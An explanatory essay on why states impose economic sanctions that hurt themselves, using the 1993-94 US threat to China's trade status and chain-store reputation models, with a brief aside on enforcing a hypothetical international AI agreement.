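# Reputation as a reason to impose sanctions that hurt the sender

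## Why a state would punish another at its own expense

Governments impose economic sanctions, such as import and export limits, asset freezes, investment bans and aid cuts, to change another country's policy. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count about 600 programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. Sanctions usually hurt the state that imposes them as well, and they often fail to change the other state's policy. One explanation for why governments impose sanctions anyway is that other governments are watching, and will be readier to believe a state's later threats if it carries out this one.

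### The threat to China's trade status

In 1980 the United States granted China most-favoured-nation (MFN) status, which meant that Chinese goods faced the same ordinary tariffs as goods from nearly every other country. The status came up for renewal every year. After the Chinese government killed pro-democracy demonstrators at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, each renewal became a fight over human rights. Congress passed conditions on renewal in 1991 and again in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed them both times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*.

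Bush's successor, Clinton, made the threat himself. In his *Statement on Most-Favored-Nation Trade Status for China* of 28 May 1993, Clinton (1993) extended the status for twelve months and said that renewal the next year would depend on "significant progress" on human rights. The areas he would examine included the release of people China had jailed for peacefully expressing their political beliefs, the protection of Tibet's religion and culture, and compliance with an agreement on prison labour.

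A year later Secretary of State Warren Christopher reported that China had not made significant progress overall. On 26 May 1994 Clinton (1994), in *The President's News Conference*, accepted that finding but renewed the status and cut the link between human rights and the annual renewal, which removed his main threat. China had, however, resolved all the outstanding emigration cases and signed a memorandum on prison labour. Clinton also kept the sanctions dating from Tiananmen and added a ban on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. Cockburn (1994), in *Clinton retreats on China rights*, reported that Beijing had shown every sign of regarding the annual review as an empty threat.

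Critics complained that the retreat would hurt the United States' standing far beyond China. The Congressional Record's *United States-China Act of 1994* (1994) contains the House debate of 9 August on a bill to withdraw the status from goods made by the Chinese army and state enterprises. Representative Jim Bunning of Kentucky said that American credibility as a world leader would be "devastated" if the House did nothing. He argued that the country would have shown that it stood on principle against Cuba or Laos, whose trade was worth little, but gave way to a big market.

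Bunning wanted the sanctions, so he had reason to exaggerate the damage from dropping them. Richard Fisher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, opposed them and had no such motive. In *The Collapse of Clinton's China Policy*, Fisher (1994) thought Clinton was right to renew but still held that the affair had damaged American prestige and credibility in Asia. However, he criticized the threat as well as the retreat. He quoted a memo by Winston Lord, the assistant secretary of state for Asia, who warned that Asians saw Washington's tactics as unsettling the relationships on which the region's peace and prosperity rested. Following through on the threat would not have eased this worry, because it was about a government that threatens trade too readily.

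The political scientist Katja Kleinberg later turned the complaint into a testable claim. In *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (2008), she argues that each failure to carry out the threat made the United States look less willing to use its economic power, both to China and to any government that might face an American threat later. Those governments would then be less inclined to give way, and Washington would have to impose sanctions more often to get the same results. She presents the China case as an illustration. The United States was involved in other sanctions disputes during the same years, which may have repaired its record or made it worse.

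### The terms

The sender is the state that threatens or imposes sanctions, and the target is the state it threatens or sanctions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) adds that the sender must have made a political demand that the target could meet. An observer is a state that is neither sender nor target but may learn from what happens between them. In 1994 the observers were North Korea, whose nuclear programme Washington was trying to stop, and in principle every other government that could lose trade with the United States.

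Costly sanctions impose an economic or political loss on the sender as well as on the target. Once the target has refused to comply, the sender can follow through by imposing the sanctions it threatened, or back down by dropping the threat. Real cases fit these categories only loosely. Clinton backed down on trade status, but China had partly complied and the ban on guns was itself a small punishment, so an observer could have seen the outcome as a clear defeat or as a compromise.

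A reputation for resolve is what others believe, from a sender's past conduct, about its willingness to bear costs to carry out its threats. Lord's memo touched on a different reputation, for reliability, which is what others believe about whether a state will keep trade, finance and supply open. General deterrence means discouraging other states from the conduct being punished. Revoking China's status might have failed completely as pressure on China and still have worked as general deterrence, if another government had seen China's losses and decided to treat its own dissidents with more care.

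### What the sender pays

The most direct cost is lost exports. When a government forbids its firms to sell to the target, the firms lose that revenue and have to look for other buyers, who may not exist. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, followed American suppliers after Washington barred them from selling certain advanced technologies to selected Chinese firms. The suppliers struggled to find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their market value fell by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell too. The $130 billion is a loss to shareholders, who were pricing in years of missing profits, not a yearly cost to the American economy. It does show that a narrow measure can cost a few firms a great deal.

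Sanctions can reduce exports well beyond what either side intends. In *Friendly fire*, Crozet and Hinz (2020) estimate that the sanctions Western states and Russia imposed on each other from 2014 cost the sanctioning countries $42 billion in exports, or 0.3% of their total. The senders caused most of this loss themselves, since most of it came from products that Russia's retaliation did not directly target. Crozet and Hinz attribute it to a general increase in the risk of doing business with Russia.

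Import restrictions raise prices in the country that imposes them. If China had lost its status, American tariffs on Chinese goods would have risen, and American importers would have paid them. Shops would have passed the increase on to their customers. Manufacturers that used Chinese parts would have paid more for them or switched to suppliers they had previously passed over, and either way their products would have become more expensive. Opponents of the 1994 bill said that it would disrupt up to $17 billion of imports, about half of what China sold to the United States, while Bunning put the share at one-sixth. The estimates differed partly because it was hard to tell Chinese state firms from private ones.

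The target can also retaliate. In the same debate, according to the Congressional Record, Representative Gary Ackerman of New York warned that China could strike back at nearly $8.8 billion of American exports and about 180,000 jobs. Clinton had cited 150,000 jobs, and a business council had cited 100,000. These figures include all jobs that depended on the trade or were at risk, and many of those workers would have found other customers or other work. The figures still mattered politically because the companies at risk knew it and lobbied hard.

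According to the review by Felbermayr and colleagues, the cost to senders is usually short-lived and small relative to the whole economy, because senders tend to be larger than their targets and can choose whether, when and how to impose sanctions. Because senders have this choice, the average leaves out threats that governments dropped as too expensive, such as the China threat of 1993. The argument from reputation is needed for these expensive threats, since a modest chance of success against the target is reason enough to impose cheap sanctions.

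### Why a sender might do better to give up

Suppose the target has refused and the sender thinks only about this dispute. Write *b* for what compliance would be worth to the sender, *c* for what the sanctions would cost it, and *p* for the chance that the target gives way once they begin. Leaving aside any satisfaction in the punishment itself, following through pays only if

*p* × *b* > *c*.

If compliance is worth 10 to the sender and the sanctions cost it 2, it can expect to gain from imposing them only if they have more than a one-in-five chance of working. Its annoyance and the money it has already spent on making the threat don't affect this calculation.

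However, a target's refusal is bad news about *p*. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target which would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede when threatened. Most successes should therefore come without any sanctions being imposed, and the remaining targets will tend to be stubborn. The record fits this. Kleinberg reports that sanctions contributed to a good outcome in about a third of the 116 cases in the best-known early collection, all of which began between 1918 and 1990. Felbermayr and colleagues find that targets change their policies in more than half of cases when researchers count threats as well as imposed sanctions.

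Refusal does not reduce *p* to zero, because some targets hold out thinking the sender is bluffing and may concede when it turns out not to be. China may have been such a target, if Cockburn read Beijing correctly. But Clinton remarked that no other nation had joined the United States in its policy, so China was free to sell elsewhere and less likely to back down. Considering only the costs and benefits of this dispute, dropping the threat was at least defensible.

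The same difficulty appears in formal theory. In *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) model two governments that quarrel over part of the target's output in two successive periods. In each period they can strike a bargain or resort to sanctions, which waste resources that a bargain would have saved. Rational governments never use sanctions in the last period, because no later gain can make up for the waste. They sometimes do in the earlier period, when one of them expects to bargain from a better position later. In this model, the reason to punish therefore lies in the next round with the same opponent. The argument from reputation also considers what the sender can gain from other states. The standard way to formalize it is the chain-store game, in which one player faces a series of challengers and decides each time whether to inflict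 a punishment that also hurts itself.

Concern for the future also helps to explain what Drezner calls the sanctions paradox. A sender expects more future conflicts with an adversary than with an ally, so it cares more about its reputation and relative position and is more willing to threaten sanctions, even at considerable cost to itself. The adversary expects the same conflicts and fears that yielding now will weaken it in all of them, so Drezner predicts that adversaries will concede least and allies most.

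### Motive, effect and value

People who defend costly sanctions on grounds of reputation often make three claims without distinguishing them. The first, about *motive*, is that senders punish for the sake of their reputation. The second, about *effect*, is that punishment changes other states' beliefs or conduct. The third, about *value*, is that this change is worth the sender's losses. Bunning made all three claims in his speech. He urged Congress to act so that the world would see American resolve, and he assumed both that the world would draw that lesson and that the lesson was worth some lost trade.

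A president may impose sanctions to protect the country's reputation, sincerely believing that the world is watching, and have no effect on it because most governments have paid no attention. Sanctions imposed for other reasons can also affect a country's reputation. If Clinton had revoked China's trade status only to satisfy human rights groups at home, other governments might still have concluded that American threats were serious. The effect can also be too small to justify the sanctions. Suppose revocation had cost the United States most of its $8 billion of exports to China, and its only result abroad had been that one small country settled a minor trade dispute a year early. The sanctions would have had some deterrent effect, but not enough to justify the lost exports.

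The claims about motive, effect and value also need different evidence. Evidence of motive would include what officials said in private and whether governments punish more often when they expect further challenges. Evidence of effect has to show that observers later acted differently than they would have without the sanctions. Judging value requires comparing the sender's losses with the harm the sanctions prevented, including harm from the violations they deterred, which nobody can count directly.

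Scholars also mix these claims. To explain why governments go on using sanctions that fail, Felbermayr and colleagues argue that even failed sanctions make threats more credible, and so produce cheap successes in many other cases. This argument uses a claim about the effect of sanctions to explain governments' motives, and it includes a judgement about the value of sanctions. The high success rate of threats gives the argument some support, but less than it seems to. A small country that faces the loss of its largest market may give in because the risk is too great, even if the sender has no record of carrying out threats. To show that reputation made the difference, researchers would have to find that similar threats succeed more often when the sender has carried out earlier ones.

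An AI agreement here means an international agreement that limits how states or their companies develop or use advanced AI. The same three claims would need separate answers under such an agreement, because a government that cut off trade with a violator would bear part of the loss itself and might gain little except making the next state tempted to cheat more cautious.

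## The chain-store argument applied to sanctions

The formal case for punishing one state to deter others began with a story about shops in the economist Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A company has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local trader is considering opening a rival shop. The traders decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival opens, the company can share the market or start a price war that hurts both shops. In Selten's payoffs, as given in Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), a trader who stays out earns 1 and leaves the company 5, sharing gives each of them 2, and a price war gives both nothing. The company therefore earns less by fighting than by sharing in any one town, so it would have a reason to fight only if that deterred traders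 in other towns.

A government that imposes costly sanctions, the sender, is in a similar position to the company. The traders correspond to 20 states that might each do something the sender wants to prevent. Each state has one chance to violate, and the states whose turn comes later are the observers. If the sender demands a change, as Clinton did, refusing the demand counts as the violation. The numbers below follow the version of the game in Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*.

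| What happens | The state gets | The sender gets |
|---|---|---|
| The state complies | 0 | 2 |
| It violates and the sender lets it pass | 0.5 | 0 |
| It violates and the sender punishes | −0.5 | −1 |

A state would comply if it expected sanctions, because it would lose more from them than it would gain from a violation. But punishing lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and does not undo the violation. The game assumes that the target never gives way under sanctions, so punishing can benefit the sender only by influencing what other states do afterwards. The sender's payoff of 2 for compliance could be any number above 1, meaning that the sender gains more from preventing one violation than it loses from punishing one.

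### Why no punishment survives

Selten solved the game by starting at the end, a method called backward induction. If the twentieth state violates, the sender can lose 1 by punishing it or lose nothing by letting the violation pass. No later state is left to deter, so the sender lets it pass. The twentieth state foresees this and violates.

Punishing the nineteenth state would not deter the twentieth, which will violate whatever happens, so the sender would lose 1 and gain nothing. The nineteenth state can work out that the sender will let its violation pass too, so it violates. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth state, the seventeenth and so on back to the first, so all 20 states violate and the sender never punishes anyone.

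A long record of punishments would make no difference. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that a newcomer who had watched the company fight every earlier rival would still expect it to share the next market. The newcomer bases this prediction on the company's interests, which everyone knows and past fights have not changed.

In another outcome, every state holds back because it expects punishment, so the sender never has to impose sanctions. Game theorists usually reject this outcome because the sender would not carry out its threat if a state defied it.

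Selten accepted the logic but did not think that well-informed people would follow it. The paradox is what he called the "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, uses Selten's payoffs to show why fighting is tempting. Suppose the company fights the first seven rivals and the next nine traders then stay out. It earns 45 from those nine towns, more than the 40 it would get by sharing all 20 markets. To enter, the eighth trader would have to stake money on a prediction that had failed seven times. Selten thought the limits of human reasoning explained the paradox, and he warned readers not to treat the story as a model of a real situation.

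The induction works only if everyone can foresee the last occasion, and governments rarely know which dispute will be their last. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains that the argument cannot start if the game goes on forever, or if each round has the same small chance of being the last. The induction still works if the game will end at an uncertain time before some fixed date, because the time left shrinks to zero.

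Removing the end of the game creates a different problem because almost any behaviour becomes possible. If the players are patient enough, the sender may punish every violation while everyone complies, or punish none while everyone violates. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no player could gain by changing only its own plan. Because the theory allows both, a government cannot use it to determine whether punishing China would have changed what North Korea expected.

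Rosenthal kept the assumption of a last occasion but questioned whether states could be certain what the sender would do on it. The twentieth state might think the sender could still punish, by mistake or for a reason the model leaves out, and would then expect to gain less by violating. If states also believe that a sender is more likely to punish when punishing hurts it less, this doubt grows as the reasoning moves back to earlier occasions, and most of the early states do not violate. Rosenthal did not derive the probabilities of punishment and left the players to judge them.

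### A small chance that the sender is tough

Kreps and Wilson modeled this doubt by assuming that the sender is one of two types. A tough type prefers punishing a violation to letting it pass, for example because its leaders enjoy punishing. A weak type has the payoffs in the table and would rather let any single violation pass. The sender knows its own type, but the other states know only the probability *p* that it is tough.

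 Here *p* no longer means the chance that sanctions work.

A tough sender always punishes, so a sender that lets a violation pass must be weak. Once the other states know the sender is weak, Selten's induction applies and all of them violate. A weak sender can prevent this only by punishing violations as a tough sender would.

A state gains 0.5 if its violation goes unpunished and loses 0.5 if it is punished, so it holds back when it thinks punishment is more likely than not. On the last occasion, only a tough sender punishes, so the state holds back if *p* is above 0.5.

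With two occasions left and *p* below 0.5, a weak sender has some reason to punish, since this may persuade the last state to hold back. But it must punish only sometimes. If it always punished, the last state would learn nothing from punishment, *p* would stay the same and the last state would violate anyway. If it never punished, any punishment would prove that the sender was tough and the last state would hold back, so a weak sender would do better to punish.

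In the only stable solution, the weak sender punishes just often enough that a punishment raises *p* to 0.5, where the last state is indifferent. By Bayes' rule, the new *p* is the old *p* divided by the total chance of punishment from either type, so that chance must be 2*p* for the new *p* to be 0.5. With two occasions left, a state therefore holds back if *p* is above 0.25, because the chance of punishment then exceeds one half.

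Each additional occasion halves this threshold. With *n* occasions left, a state holds back if

*p* > 0.5ⁿ.

Kreps and Wilson trace the case in which *p* starts at 0.1. The table shows what happens at each point if *p* is still 0.1 by then.

| Occasions left | Threshold for *p* | What the state does | How often a weak sender would punish a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Violates | Never |
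| 2 | 0.25 | Violates | 1 time in 9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | Violates | 1 time in 3 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | Holds back | 7 times in 9 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | Holds back | Always |

With three occasions left, the total chance of punishment is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. That is less than one half, so the state violates. If the sender punishes the violation, *p* rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and the next state is indifferent between violating and holding back. If the sender lets the violation pass, *p* falls to zero and the last two states violate freely. With four occasions left, the chance of punishment is 0.8, so the state holds back.

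Over 20 occasions, the first 17 states comply, so the sender does not have to punish them. A weak sender can expect a total payoff of 34, compared with zero in Selten's solution.

Even if the probability *p* that the sender is tough is only one in a thousand, a state still holds back when ten or more occasions remain. Deterrence can survive even when every state knows that the sender is weak, as long as the states are unsure whether the others know it too.

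The result is much more sensitive to how tempting the violation is. Suppose a state gains 0.9 from an unpunished violation and loses only 0.1 from a punished one. The threshold becomes 0.9ⁿ, and with *p* at 0.1 a state holds back only if at least 22 occasions remain, instead of four. These occasions can come from 22 states or from one state with 22 chances. But an AI agreement might offer far fewer, since few states could violate it and one violation might end the game.

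The sender also has to care about the future. In the example, a weak sender gives up at the first violation if it values each occasion less than a third as much as the one before. A government that expected to lose office before the next dispute might well value that dispute so little.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by assuming that rivals are uncertain about something different. Their company always loses by fighting in a single market, but its rivals see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, either fighting every entrant or sharing the market with every entrant. The rivals' other opportunities also vary, and some are so poor that a rival may enter even when it is certain of a price war. This makes the model more realistic for sanctions, because in Kreps and Wilson's example no state violates until three occasions remain, whereas real governments often defy threats and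 suffer sanctions with many more disputes to come.

### Why only backing down is informative

With five or more occasions left, a weak sender in the example punishes every violation, as a tough one would. Observers therefore learn about the sender's type only if it backs down, and *p* stays at 0.1 after each punishment.

The sender in the example already has enough credibility to deter the next state, and it punishes to avoid losing it. The common idea is that a sender builds up credibility each time it punishes. If the first of the 20 states violated, a weak sender would lose 1 by punishing it and could then expect 32 from the compliance of later states. If it let the violation pass, it would lose all 32. The model fits the statistical finding that backing down matters more than punishing.

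Punishment is slightly more informative in Milgrom and Roberts's version. The first price war proves that the company does not follow a rule of sharing with every rival. After that, if many markets remain, rivals are certain or nearly certain that the company will fight again, so they learn little when it does.

The argument depends heavily on how observers interpret a retreat. If neither type of sender would ever back down, Bayes' rule does not determine what observers should conclude from a retreat. Kreps and Wilson assume that observers take it as proof of weakness and never change their minds. A milder reaction would also work, provided that *p* falls below 0.0625 in the example. If it stayed higher, just as many later states would hold back as before, and a weak sender would rather retreat than accept the losses from punishing.

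When Clinton renewed China's trade status, observers could well have treated it as a compromise or as an exception for an unusually large market. If Washington expected them to be this lenient, it had little reputation to protect by punishing China. Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose a model in which a reputation is easy to destroy, and they think reputation is powerful because it is fragile.

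### Allies and adversaries

The states in the chain-store game all have the same relationship to the sender. *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability* (Alt, Calvert and Humes, 1988) uses a reputation model to study a dominant state and the smaller states around it. It starts from the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that an orderly world economy needs one dominant state, or hegemon, to maintain it. Some versions describe a benevolent hegemon that bears the cost alone, and others a coercive one that makes smaller states contribute.

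Alt and colleagues argue that reputation unites the two versions. If allies are unsure how willing the hegemon is to punish, it may punish a disobedient ally at a loss so that the others keep cooperating. It then coerces one ally and also takes a loss to maintain an order from which the rest may benefit. On this view, the limits of a hegemon's power arise naturally in games about reputation. Their example is OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. A large producer such as Saudi Arabia can punish members that exceed their quotas by pumping more oil, but the lower price reduces its own income too.

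Punishment can hurt the sender far more when the target also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson consider a sender that repeatedly faces the same state and does not know whether that state would violate even if certain of punishment. The state has a reason to keep violating, because holding back would reveal that sanctions could deter it. The sender has a reason to keep punishing, because stopping would reveal that it was weak. Both lose in every round, and each continues because the other might give up in the next.

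This resembles Drezner's explanation of why adversaries concede least. It also suggests that establishing a reputation should hurt a sender less against states it will face only once. Such a state would gain nothing later from seeming stubborn, so it nearly always complies at once if sanctions would hurt it enough.

### Punishing when nobody else is watching

A sender can have good reason to impose sanctions that hurt it even if no third party is watching. Eaton and Engers (1990), in *Sanctions*, model one sender and one target that know each other's interests and are both harmed by sanctions. If the two governments act simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds, the threat of sanctions achieves nothing, for the same reason as in Selten's game. If they expect to deal with each other indefinitely and are patient enough, the sender can obtain lasting compliance, because a permanent improvement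 in the target's behaviour is worth a limited period of losses.

Eaton and Engers then let the governments take turns, and here the design of the sanctions matters. If sanctions stay in place until the sender's next decision, whatever the target does in the meantime, the sender can win concessions only if it actually imposes sanctions from time to time. One possible result is a cycle in which the target complies under sanctions, the sender lifts them, the target resumes its old behaviour and the sender imposes them again.

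Other sanctions end as soon as the target complies. Eaton and Engers give the example of the American law that linked most-favoured-nation status to free emigration. The threat of such sanctions can be enough, and how much the target concedes usually depends on how much the sanctions would hurt each side and how patient each side is. In the published version, also called *Sanctions* (1992), Eaton and Engers combine each government's patience and suffering into a measure of its toughness. The sender's toughness relative to the target's determines how much the sender can obtain, and sanctions that harm the target less sometimes work better.

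In Eaton and Engers's model, the sender's toughness is already known, so punishment reveals nothing about it. A government that accepts heavy losses may instead be thinking about its next dispute with the same target, and its losses are not evidence that it cares what observers believe. The chain-store argument predicts that senders will punish more readily when many other states might soon commit violations, while in their model other states make no difference.

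### Commitments and outside information

Kreps and Wilson do not explain why a sender might be tough. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that a company could have made itself tough by committing in advance to fight. A government might try to do the same by passing a law that requires sanctions against any violator. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) ask whether a sender would choose such a commitment if other states had a small chance of misreading it. They find that the sender would not, and that Selten's result holds again in full.

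Suppose a tough sender has committed itself to punish on certain occasions. The last of these punishments is useful only if it deters the state whose turn it is, because every later state will violate anyway. A weak sender would have imitated the tough one until now, so that state still thinks the sender is tough with probability 0.1. It also knows that a weak sender would stop imitating at this point, because no later state can be deterred. It faces only a 0.1 chance of punishment, so it violates.

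The sender would therefore do better to leave this last punishment out of its plan. Other states would not notice the change, because they expect a particular plan and treat any sign of a different one as a misreading. The punishment before it then becomes the last, and the sender would do better to drop that one for the same reason. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude commitments to punish at random and acknowledge that including them might change the result. Their argument also does not apply to a government that actually prefers to punish. It does suggest that observers have to believe such governments may exist, and that a promise to act like one is not enough.

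Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they say that game theory offers no help in choosing it. We need historical and statistical evidence to tell whether governments hold the beliefs that the argument requires.

In the models so far, observers learn about the sender's type only from how it responds to violations. Real governments also follow one another's elections, budgets and public debates. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds such information to the chain-store game. After every occasion, whether or not a state has violated, everyone receives a signal about the sender's type. A longer future then gives a weak sender more to gain from its reputation, but it also leaves more time for the signals to reveal that the sender is weak.

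If punishing hurts the sender less than a certain limit, the original result holds, and with enough occasions ahead a state complies even if it thinks the sender is very unlikely to be tough. Above the limit, a state that starts with a low enough *p* violates however many occasions remain. The limit is higher if the sender is more patient, values compliance more or can do more harm to violators. It is lower if violators gain more from violating.

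The value of a weak sender's reputation is limited even if the sender is perfectly patient, because outside signals tend to wear the reputation down and on average it lasts only a finite time. Suppose such a sender could expect its reputation to deter eight violations before the signals destroyed it. Punishing would then be worth at most about eight deterred violations, even if thousands of disputes remained. As the signals become more revealing, the limit falls towards zero, and a weak sender does no better than it would in a single dispute.

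Other governments had plenty of outside information about the United States in 1994, including Clinton's public remarks about jobs and the lobbying by American companies. Revoking China's status would also have been expensive. If Clinton had revoked it anyway, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Washington would be unwilling to bear that expense again.

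## What other states must infer for a reputation to form

In the chain-store game, every state watches every earlier occasion and revises its beliefs correctly. Real governments may do neither. Suppose Clinton had revoked China's trade status in 1994. To make North Korea more cautious about its nuclear programme, this would have had to affect North Korean officials in several ways. They would have had to:

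1. notice what had happened to China;
2. attribute it to the character of the United States, meaning a general willingness to bear losses, and not to circumstances peculiar to China;
3. expect the same willingness in a dispute about nuclear weapons;
4. expect it to continue under the next president;
5. give it enough weight to change a decision.

If any of these steps fails, North Korea behaves as it would have anyway. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from military crises, where resolve means willingness to risk war.

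### Whether anyone notices

Political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain doubts that governments follow each other's disputes closely enough for reputations to form. In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), she argues that states would have to study everything from wars to quarrels over fishing rights, draw the same lesson and apply it consistently years later. Even the parties to a conflict often cannot agree on who won.

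General deterrence does not need that much attention, however. Only the states considering a similar violation have to notice, and they have good reason to find out what happened to the last violator. Publicity also helps. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, point out that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know whether others did. Governments usually announce sanctions, and the firms that lose business complain openly, so sanctions probably become common knowledge more easily than many military incidents do.

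### Character or circumstances

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) makes the best-known case against the second step. It studies a series of crises before the First World War and uses social psychology to explain how observers interpret them. Mercer argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary is pleased, assumes that the situation forced the retreat and does not count on another. When the state stands firm, the adversary is displeased and decides that the state is stubborn by nature. Adversaries can therefore gain a reputation for resolve with each other, but rarely one for weakness. Allies would make the opposite error, because they dislike a friend's retreat and welcome its firmness.

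This is almost the reverse of Kreps and Wilson's example, in which observers learn only from backing down. If Mercer is right, Clinton's retreat over China did little harm to American credibility in North Korea and may have done more harm in South Korea. Mercer also found that leaders worried about their reputations and were often mistaken. He gives the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility depended on the response to North Korea's invasion of the South (quoted in Appel 2013, *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*).

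But an explanation based on circumstances can still encourage other violators, because circumstances recur. If observers decided that Clinton gave way only because trade with China was so valuable, every other government that traded heavily with the United States would learn that it could probably defy Washington too. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Mercer's case studies cannot rule out this possibility.

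Observers who do attribute an act to character may disagree about which trait it reveals. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) finds that hawkish citizens worry that their country will look inconsistent, while dovish ones worry equally that it will look belligerent. Foreign officials could split the same way over whether a sender that imposes sanctions is resolute or merely aggressive.

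### Past conduct or present interests

Daryl Press disputes the last step, that past conduct matters enough to change a decision. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examines how German leaders judged British and French threats during the crises of the 1930s. They believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Press concludes that leaders in a crisis look at the stakes and the forces on each side rather than at whether the other side kept its word before. His book *Calculating Credibility* (2005) extends the argument to American policymakers in the Cold War. Applied to sanctions, the argument implies that a potential violator would consider how much trade the sender stands to lose and how much it cares about the issue, and would give little weight to what the sender did to some other country.

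Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that nobody can directly observe how much a government cares about an issue, and that its past conduct is some of the best evidence. Officials who have concluded that a rival cares little will say so without listing the incidents that convinced them. They will also have reached this conclusion before the crisis began, while Press looked mainly at what leaders said during crises.

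Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 illustrates both points. The Argentine foreign minister, Costa Mendez, reasoned that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had dealt with colonial disputes by bargaining rather than by force, most recently in Rhodesia. He and his colleagues inferred that Britain would not fight for the Falklands. They discussed these precedents before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered. The inference was wrong, since Britain did fight, but it contributed to the decision to invade.

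This reply makes the theory harder to test in the archives. If past conduct shapes estimates of interest without being mentioned in later discussions, its absence from the records is only weak evidence against the theory. Testing the theory therefore depends largely on statistical evidence.

### The record of military disputes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a list of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they asked whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the other had recently backed down, meaning that it had yielded without using force. They assumed that the effect of backing down fades by a tenth each year and vanishes after a decade. They controlled for military and economic strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the state had recently been in.

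| What the state did the year before | Its chance of facing a new challenge, compared with a state that had not done so for ten years |
|---|---|
| Backed down | More than twice as high |
| Backed down, counting only challengers that were not involved | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Used force and won | About a third lower |

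The 60% figure matters most here because it concerns observers. It also contradicts Mercer's claim that adversaries excuse a retreat. However, as Chamberlain objects, the study measures how disputes ended, not what anyone believed about the states involved. A government close to collapse might back down in one dispute and soon face another because its neighbours can see it is in trouble. The retreat would then predict the challenge without causing it. The controls for strength only partly address this, since they would miss many temporary weaknesses.

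The results also show that lessons from one kind of dispute carry over poorly to others. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller, statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges. Disputes over who should govern a country followed much the same pattern as territorial disputes, but disputes over policy did not, possibly because that category is so varied. This leaves a serious gap in the argument about sanctions, since senders usually impose them to change a policy.

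Case studies support the same conclusion. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite Ted Hopf's finding that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what Washington would do in Europe or East Asia. Dafoe and colleagues accordingly define a reputation for resolve as one for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. For such a reputation to form in 1994, North Korea would have had to put a dispute about Chinese dissidents in the same class as its own dispute about plutonium.

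Even a small change in belief might affect a decision if each side reacts to the other. According to *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, a state that comes to see its opponent as more resolved may become less resolved itself, which encourages the opponent further. A survey experiment found evidence of this reasoning.

### Leaders and states

A reputation that a president builds by imposing sanctions that hurt the sender may carry over to a successor, or it may disappear when the president leaves office. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) tested this on 1,804 people in the United States in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. Participants read about a dispute between countries A and B and estimated the chance that A would stand firm. Their average estimate was 35% if A had backed down in earlier disputes with B and 80% if it had stood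 firm.

Most of this effect remained after a change of leader. A's earlier conduct under a different leader still changed the estimate by about 35 percentage points. Having the same leader in both disputes added 16 points if that leader had very little control over foreign policy, and 24 points if the leader had complete control. A more realistic scenario about the United States and Iran gave similar results, although the leader mattered less.

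These experiments show that people readily make such inferences when given the relevant facts. They are weaker evidence about observers, because A's earlier disputes were also with B, so participants did not have to predict how A would treat a third country.

Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) puts more emphasis on individuals. It argues that leaders acquire their own reputations, mainly through what they say and do early in their tenure, when others know least about them. She supports this with survey experiments and a study of how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev judged Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. In *Roundtable Review 14-12* by Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), reviewers praise the evidence but ask how a leader's conduct becomes part of the state's reputation. Lupton answers that this may happen faster in dictatorships where one person holds most of the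 power.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states which had backed down faced about the same added risk whether or not the leader responsible was still in office. In the China case, presidents of both parties had ended up protecting the trade, so observers had good reason to think the next president would too.

### From military threats to sanctions

Observers' inferences should be weaker for sanctions than for military force. The costs of sanctions are public, as the job estimates in the China debate were, so observers often know roughly what the sender stands to lose. A government that wanted to predict how Washington would treat it could look up its own trade figures, much as the German leaders Press studied counted divisions.

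Sanctions are also gradual. A sender can begin with a few products, grant exemptions and tighten the measures later, so it may never clearly follow through or back down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo based their main measures on clear retreats and clear victories because observers could interpret a compromise or stalemate either way. Many sanctions disputes end ambiguously, as the one over China's trade status did.

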